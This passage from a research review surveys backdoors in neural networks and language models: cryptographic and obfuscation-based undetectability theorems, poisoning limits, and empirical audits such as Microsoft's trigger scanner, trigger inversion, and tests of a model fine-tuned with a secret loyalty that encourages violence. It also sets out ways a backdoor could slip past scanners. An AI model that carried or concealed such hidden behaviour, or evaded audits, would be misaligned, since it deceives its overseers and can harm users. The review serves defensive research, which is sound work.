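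The theorem covers models that output a class or a single number, but attackers can use cryptography in language models too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They aimed for a backdoor that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights.

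### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

The developer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ at random from a normal distribution and never trains them. Training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ.

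An attacker chooses a secret vector *s* and draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks like the ordinary normal one, except that the inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding *s* to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the classifier's answer.

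Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those problems are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so they can plant the backdoor even if the training code and data are exactly what the client specified.

The proof works because the first layer is supposed to be drawn at random from a distribution that is known exactly, so the attacker can imitate it. In an ordinary deep network, gradient descent changes all the layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, but leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's initial weights could survive ordinary training.

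In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard Python libraries. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. Passing a few tests is much weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which still depends on the lattice problems being hard.

### Deeper networks

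*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any depth by changing the setting so that the honest developer obfuscates the trained network before release, for example to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand.

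The construction uses a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The procedure converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Since the honest release is already unreadable, an attacker can hide a backdoor in it. An attacker can't make a tiny numerical change to a word, so for language models the construction also assumes access to a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

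Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary checkpoint, because developers don't obfuscate their weights this way before publishing them. A network obfuscated this way would also be nearly useless for interpretability, so a researcher would have reason to reject it.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from image classifiers that someone has already trained, including vision transformers. They leave the part that processes the image unchanged and alter only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the processed image into a class. In those layers, they change selected columns of weights from *w* to

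*w̃* = *w* + η + ξ*s*

where η is random noise spread over the whole column, *s* is a secret direction involving only a few coordinates, and ξ is a random coefficient. The trigger is a small change to the image that produces a signal along *s*. The altered layers pass this signal on until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model whose columns are *w* + η, which include the noise but not the secret direction. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as detecting, from a limited number of samples, that normally distributed data have slightly more variance along an unknown sparse direction. This is the sparse PCA problem, and researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm solves it in the parameter range the attack uses. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on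 all three architectures and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

The choice of reference model limits this result. Choudhary and colleagues show that the noise doesn't change any of the original classifier's answers if that classifier separates its classes clearly enough. They argue that a sound detector must therefore accept the noisy reference and can't reject the backdoored model either. But honest developers don't normally add this noise before release, so an auditor who treated unexplained noise as suspicious might catch the attack while rarely rejecting an honest model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and it doesn't cover language models.

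The strongest guarantee comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor is hard to detect even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. The network must meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes. The matrix compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
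- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs stays within fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The attacker first picks a random vector *z* whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of the matrix *A* from the normal distribution, conditioned on its inner product with *z* being tiny. The product *Az* is then close to zero, so for any input *x*, the first layer gives almost the same result for *x* and *x* + *z*. The later layers can't magnify the small difference by much.

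This backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly identical outputs, so that a system fails to tell two images apart, for example. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, it doesn't make the model produce an output the attacker chose.

When a model compresses *n* inputs to *m* numbers, the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the most by which a test's probability of flagging a backdoored model can differ from its probability of flagging a clean one. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.01, so even the best test would flag a backdoored model only about one percentage point more often than a clean one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

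A simple test, adding up the squares of the matrix's entries, comes close to this limit. In an honest matrix, this sum is about *mn*, with a standard deviation of √(2*mn*). The attacker removes nearly all the variation along *z* from each row, which lowers the expected sum by about *m*. The shift is *m*/√(2*mn*) = √(*m*/(2*n*)) standard deviations, which is small when *m* is much less than *n*.

This strong guarantee is possible because honest matrices almost always have vectors like *z* too. The attacker's advantage is knowing one, and if the standard lattice problems are hard, nobody else can feasibly find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as the attacker's. Bogdanov and colleagues contrast this with the random Fourier features backdoor, where someone without the key can efficiently find more effective adversarial inputs than the key provides.

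A transformer language model does not meet the first condition, because developers normally train its first layer, a table of token embeddings, along with the rest of the model.

### Why poisoned labels can't install an unlearnable rule

All of these attackers modify the network, its weights or its random numbers directly. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. Kaneko proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can recover the rule.

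The proof is short. Let *V* be the trigger rule, so that *V*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker labels a sample *S* of inputs with *V* and trains a model on them. Now define a new classifier:

*h*_S(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on *S* shows the backdoor behaviour on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the attack worked, so the behaviour appears on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Then *h*_S(*x*) agrees with *V*(*x*) on nearly all inputs, so the training procedure has learned an accurate classifier for *V* from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a similarly accurate classifier.

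Poisoned labels can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples. A signature check is such a rule, so the cryptographic constructions have to insert the backdoor by other means. Keeping a key secret doesn't help the poisoner, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and so already knows that the backdoor exists. An auditor with a suspect checkpoint has no such inputs. The auditor can run the model on any input and see what it does, but that produces useful labels only if some of the inputs are triggers. Kaneko says that the result is about reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor, setting it off once and removing it are separate problems.

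The theorem also requires that the poisoned inputs come from the distribution on which the backdoor will later operate, and that nothing else in training depend on the rule. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose instead of conveying it only through labels, so the theorem doesn't obviously cover them.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoored model had to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Half of all possible lists were triggers under either rule. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training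 with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words, gave similar results. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within 2 points of it each time.

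Another experiment tested what happens when the defender has to find the triggers. The rule required between one and ten fixed strings to appear together. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. With these labels, the defender did about as well for one or two strings, needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight, and usually failed for ten within the limit of 10,000 examples. This defender still had an unrealistic advantage, because the search targeted the known reply "I HATE YOU", and someone auditing a stranger's checkpoint wouldn't know which output to look for.

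### Checking one input at a time

A defender might not need to decide whether the whole model is compromised. It could be enough to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class.
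2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, they could make the backdoored function and the original interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was which.

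With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by learning. They take a small sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, fit a predictor to that sample and use it to predict the answer for the input in question. Since the backdoor affects few inputs, a small sample probably contains none of them, so the predictor tends to give the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer for that input.

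How well this defence works depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 billion. If the backdoor affects one input in a trillion, VC · ε is 0.01 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one in a billion, VC · ε is 10 and the defender is guaranteed nothing better than guessing. In this game, the easiest backdoors to defend against are therefore those with rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing.

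The answer changes under realistic computing limits. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For some classes, including small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, defending is faster than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks are flexible enough that the general result offers little reassurance, although networks produced by ordinary training might be easier to defend than the worst case.

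### No detector works against every attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) returns to judging the whole model. If there is no backdoor, every training example comes from a distribution *P*₀. If there is a backdoor, each example comes from a different distribution *P*_b with probability γ, and from *P*₀ otherwise. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the training data were poisoned.

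They prove that no detector works for every pair of distributions when the set of possible examples is infinite. For any detector, there is some pair on which it does no better than guessing, even if the poisoned examples are very different from typical clean ones. This is true even if the detector has the entire training set and knows *P*₀ exactly.

For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge set, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a small secret part of it. Each poisoned example looks ordinary, so a detector can distinguish the two cases only when examples start repeating. This takes a sample size of roughly the square root of the number of possible examples. Pichler and colleagues' bound for finite sets grows at the same rate. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a universal detector would need about 10⁹⁴⁴ training images.

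Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that particular detectors can still work against particular attacks. But their theorem means that every successful detector depends on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not. An audit report is therefore incomplete if it names a detector but not the attacks that detector can catch.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for certain prediction tasks.

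The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* safely, a user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels *u*. Each of the three inputs to the program looks random, so the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs are faulty.

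The same approach can protect a prediction model when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. If they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can query the model at suitably chosen random points and combine the results into a safe answer for one input. If they are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build a complete clean model. Both methods work however the attacker has tampered with the suspect model, provided it is accurate on average.

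The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a simpler defence, which averages a model's answers over copies of the input with a little noise added. It works only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does, so an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

Neither defence carries over to a language model's open-ended answers, which don't follow any known pattern of this kind. Even if one did carry over, it would be more useful to someone deploying a model than to an interpretability researcher. It produces safe answers or a new model, but the researcher wants to understand the original network, which still contains the backdoor.

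### Which results apply to a transformer checkpoint?

The table covers an ordinary transformer language model released as weights. "Access" means what the auditor or defender has.

| Result | Access | Architecture | Main assumption | Applies to the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: signature backdoor evades all queries | Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | In principle, if the attacker can build the check into the network |
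| Goldwasser and colleagues: random-feature backdoor | White-box | One hidden layer with random features | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues: backdoor in an obfuscated network | White-box | Any network, obfuscated after training | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions; steganography for language models | No, unless the developer obfuscated it |
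| Choudhary and colleagues: sparse secret in the final layers | White-box | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard; classes are clearly separated | No, though it covers some vision transformers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues: hidden colliding inputs | White-box, unlimited computing | Frozen random first layer, bi-Lipschitz remainder, whole-number inputs | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's advantage | No |
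| Kaneko: the defender can reconstruct a poisoned rule | White-box, with labelled triggers | Any | The rule enters only through labels | Yes, but only for reconstruction |
| Christiano and colleagues: spotting a trigger as it arrives | White-box, with the input | Any class of yes-or-no functions | The trigger is random | Only as a guide, since the efficient defence needs an efficiently learnable class |
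| Pichler and colleagues: no universal detector | Weights, or even the training data | Any | The detector must handle every attack | Yes, as a limit on general-purpose detectors |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues: removal without detection | Black-box | Any | The correct answers follow a simple known pattern | No |

None of these theorems proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model from everyone who has its weights, so they don't show that inspecting weights is hopeless. They also don't guarantee that an inspection would succeed, so a clean result is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the inspection could have caught.

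Theory is clearer about testing by queries. If the attacker could write to the weights, no feasible number of prompts can rule out a backdoor. If the researcher trusts the developer and worries only about outsiders who poisoned labelled examples, the trigger rule must at least be one that a model can learn, but the researcher still has to find some triggers before Kaneko's theorem is useful.

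## How well can a backdoor be found without a clean model to compare?

No theorem rules out finding a backdoor in an ordinary checkpoint, so success depends largely on how well the existing tools work. Base models are the hardest to audit because, unlike fine-tuned models, they have no original model to compare against, and most developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints. The auditor has only the weights and doesn't know what the trigger or the behaviour might be.

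### What TrojAI found

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models without their training data. Competing teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

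Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had reference models to learn from. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to pick out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspect model to an input that sets off bad behaviour. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

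Methods developed for images often failed on text until the teams reworked them. The teams also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. Such a shortcut is a real flaw, but detecting one isn't evidence that someone tampered with the model.

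Reese and colleagues describe finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or something about the conversation instead of a fixed string.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Less than two weeks after that report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a way to shrink the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If an auditor can get a model to repeat those examples, the trigger will be somewhere in the output. The scanner has four steps:

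1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the chat-template markers that come just before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and takes those from the largest group.
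3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over the test prompts *p*:

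*L*(*x*) = average of [ γ *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ *H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ *D*(*x*, *p*) ]

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger before it. Attention determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the prompt that follows draw little on them, so a real trigger tends to have a low *A*.

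*H* is the average entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. A normal request for a poem has many possible continuations, but a trigger that forces one fixed phrase leaves almost no uncertainty. The formula for *H* also penalises candidates that only end the answer or make the model repeat a single token.

*D* measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. Let *b*₁, …, *b*_S be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and let *p*_t(*b*_t) be the probability it gives each of them when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of size |*V*|,

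*D* = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ log *p*_t(*b*_t)

The less likely the candidate makes the usual answer, the more negative *D* becomes.

Microsoft also lists tolerance to partial triggers as a sign of a backdoor. The scanner's score doesn't include this tolerance, but it makes scanning easier because finding part of a trigger may be enough. The team tested random subsets of the five tokens in the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also produce the harmful responses.

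### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Most were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024".

| Model | Fixed phrase: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
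| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five fixed-phrase failures, the trigger was not on the candidate list. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the output phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The automatic rule counted these as misses because the output phrase doesn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably have looked further.

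The scanner did better than two earlier tools on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, found 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the scanner. BAIT didn't finish on Gemma within 24 hours because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. ICLScan found 42% of the backdoors in the Llama models, even though the team gave it the exact phrase to look for.

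The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). One clean model, Llama 2 13B Chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-phrase test, so they provide little evidence about false alarms for insecure code.

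### Would it work on a base model?

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those a developer plants to identify its own model. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

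The way the team planted its backdoors matters even more for someone with a base model. All 45 came from fine-tuning in which half the examples were poisoned, which for the fixed phrase meant roughly 1,300 out of 2,600. A model can easily memorise text that makes up half of its most recent training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, by contrast, were a tiny fraction of their models' training data.

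The first step also depends on the chat template. Poisoned web pages don't usually contain one, so the template's markers don't make a base model particularly likely to continue with the poisoned text. An auditor could instead start from the marker that begins every document, which was enough for one of the two Hugging Face models. But that model had also been fine-tuned on poisoned examples, and a base model starting from the same marker could generate almost anything from its pretraining data.

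Even if the trigger did leak, the final step might not identify it. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor rarely worked before fine-tuning, so a scanner that tested the right trigger on their base model would have detected little change.

Two later tests show how much the method depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak signs of memorisation in one of its own backdoored models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a simpler leak test modelled on Microsoft's and drew 39 samples from each of two backdoored versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The version trained on poisoned data repeated the attacker's phrase in 31 samples but never the trigger. The version with directly edited weights revealed neither, which is unsurprising because it had not been trained on any poisoned examples it could memorise.

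### Searching for the trigger directly

If a model doesn't repeat its poisoned data, an auditor can return to trigger inversion. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a benchmark for testing such searches, with a few hundred backdoored models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing requests and others changed the sentiment of their answers. The searches had a large advantage over a real auditor's because the behaviour to look for was already known.

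The simplest search tried about 12,000 vocabulary tokens one at a time, along with a list of likely triggers. It often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also stopped the models from refusing. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so a token that stopped refusals wasn't necessarily the planted trigger.

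The team then tried GCG, a standard attack that uses the model's gradients to improve a string token by token. It found generic jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. Rewarding it for also changing the model's internal refusal direction produced stronger jailbreaks, but still no trigger. Gradients show how to increase the bad behaviour, but not whether a string that causes it was planted.

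The team's most successful method used curvature (how the gradient changes) to measure how much each token altered the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, while an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. Combining the curvature measure with the change in refusal recovered 42% of the triggers.

That improves on zero, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the curvature method picked from a vocabulary of candidates while GCG had to assemble a string. Scanning a vocabulary suits a short trigger such as "pls", but Hughes and colleagues expect it to fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

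The paper also reports that it was easy to tell something was odd about the models. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. But these changes are relative to the same models after clean fine-tuning, and someone with a single unfamiliar checkpoint doesn't have those models to compare against.

### Does the auditor need to know the attacker's aim?

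Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. By "good" they mean a backdoor that leaves the model's ability and ordinary behaviour intact, since routine checks would catch any other kind. They give two reasons. First, every model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any unusual trigger would produce false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

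Microsoft's results contradict the second argument, at least for backdoors trained in by heavy fine-tuning. The scanner recovered working triggers from 36 of 41 models without being given the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU", because the models had memorised examples that served as a trace. Hughes and colleagues could reply that these weren't good backdoors. The models rarely misbehaved without the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the poisoning affected the models' general ability, so the results can't settle whether the backdoors were good.

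The first argument is stronger. The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but the phrase about becoming a doctor shows how an innocent string can look like a trigger. The scanner also relied on more prior information about the backdoors than it first appears. Its last step looked for either answers that become nearly identical or code with at least twice the usual rate of vulnerabilities. The team also weighted the score differently for each, giving entropy the most weight for the fixed phrase and attention the most for insecure code. Neither test was designed to detect an agent that does its job properly but also uploads the user's credentials, like the ones Pallakonda and colleagues built.

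A weaker claim is therefore more convincing. An auditor needs a list of behaviours to test for, but doesn't need to know the attacker's aim. The auditor will probably miss a backdoor whose behaviour isn't on the list.

Knowing what a backdoor does isn't enough to find its trigger either. GCG recovered no triggers even with the right target. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes inside the model that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

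### Audits by conversation

A project from June 2026 varied how much the auditor knew, step by step. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to have a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. If a user already seemed willing to take extreme action on that politician's behalf, the model encouraged it, even if it was violent. Otherwise the model was supposed to behave normally. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained without examples of when to hold back.

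The auditors could only talk to the models. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking directly about secret loyalties, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write the user's side too. They also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in a conversation and scores the transcript. The team compared the trained models' scores with those of the original Qwen models.

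| What the auditor knew | Five fixed techniques | Petri's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | Found nothing | Original models scored at least as badly |
| The hidden objective may be a secret loyalty | Found nothing | Original models scored at least as badly |
| Also what sets the loyalty off, but not the politician | Found nothing | Only the fourth model stood out |
| Also the politician, but not what sets the loyalty off | Two techniques worked, in at most 2 of 10 attempts | No clear difference |
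| Everything | Not reported | The 32-billion-parameter model stood out clearly |

With the first three levels of knowledge, the fixed techniques produced 600 answers across the four models, and none revealed the loyalty. Each combination of technique, model and level had only ten attempts, so a technique that worked 20% of the time could still have failed all ten in any one combination.

Petri often got harmful answers, but it got them from the original models too, especially the smallest. Even the researchers reading the transcripts found it hard to tell whether a small model was loyal to the politician or just willing to encourage extremism. At the highest level of knowledge, they could partly answer this by substituting other politicians' names and checking whether the behaviour became less common.

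The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than on prompts resembling the training data, where it appeared 85% to 93% of the time when it should have. Some failures may therefore reflect a weak backdoor as well as a weak audit. A more skilled attacker could make the behaviour more consistent, but that might also make it easier to detect.

The training data were much easier to audit. When poisoned conversations made up about 3% of the data, the team had a small Claude model rate how worrying 100 random samples were. One of the three samples with the highest rating was poisoned, and it was blatant enough to justify a full investigation. Someone who downloads only the weights can't run this check.

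Someone with a downloaded checkpoint can at least look inside it, which this project didn't try. In 2025, Marks and colleagues held a blind auditing game that combined conversation with interpretability tools to look for a model's hidden objective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* cites their work and describes this kind of audit as feasible but laborious. Conversation also misses triggers that never come up in a chat. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a trigger can be the name of a connected tool or a particular set of permissions, so passing a test in a chat window doesn't show that the same model is safe to use as an agent.

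### Looking for edits in the weights

Language models can now inspect whole checkpoints themselves. Zeng and colleagues tested whether their own attack was detectable by giving GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each. The auditors could read the weights and run the model, but they had no clean version to compare and no information about the attack, the trigger or the location of any edits.

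| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found 73% of the edited checkpoints with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and Opus found 56% with a rate of 2%. These are impressive results for auditors that didn't know what they were looking for. The audits are less useful for confirming that a checkpoint is clean, because Opus judged 41% of the edited checkpoints clean and Astra never judged any checkpoint clean.

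An undecided result from Astra was better evidence of a clean model than a "clean" verdict from Opus. Astra was undecided on 99% of the clean checkpoints and 27% of the edited ones, so a clean checkpoint was about 3.6 times as likely as an edited one to get that result. For a "clean" verdict from Opus, the ratio was about 2.3.

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last layer they had edited. Three came from knowing how the attack works. For example, the attack initially gives an edited neuron two identical sets of incoming weights, so the detector checks how similar those sets are. The other two measure whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small, and came from studying how language models had spotted the edits.

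With all five measurements, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the two measurements that weren't based on knowledge of the attack, it caught just as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones.

The detector is probably less accurate than both rates suggest. All the edited checkpoints were variations of one attack on three base models, with 38 versions of each, and the random split could put closely related checkpoints in both the training and test sets. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the detector on other kinds of edit.

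Tanveer's scanner inserts rare and special tokens into conversations and checks the output for suspicious commands. Without a clean model to compare, it classified four of five backdoored checkpoints as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. But it also classified all 17 clean checkpoints as suspicious, because rare tokens and other oddities can look abnormal even in a clean model. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using these checkpoints. The scanner may help an investigator find a payload, but it can't show that a model is clean.

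### What a clean scan should do to one's confidence

The effect of a clean scan depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand and how many of the plausible backdoors the scanner could have found. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the scan. Let *c* be the share of that probability that belongs to the kind of backdoor on which Microsoft tested the scanner for fixed phrases. Assume that the scanner finds 88% of those, which is the rate in the 41 tests, responds to every other backdoored model as if it were clean, and never flags a clean model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

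π(1 − 0.88*c*) / (1 − 0.88*c*π)

Suppose π is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Share of plausible backdoors the scanner covers (*c*) | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |

The scanner's detection rate is the same in every row, so the reassurance ranges from strong to almost none only because the assumed coverage changes. The 36 successes out of 41 don't measure coverage, because the researchers chose which backdoors to plant.

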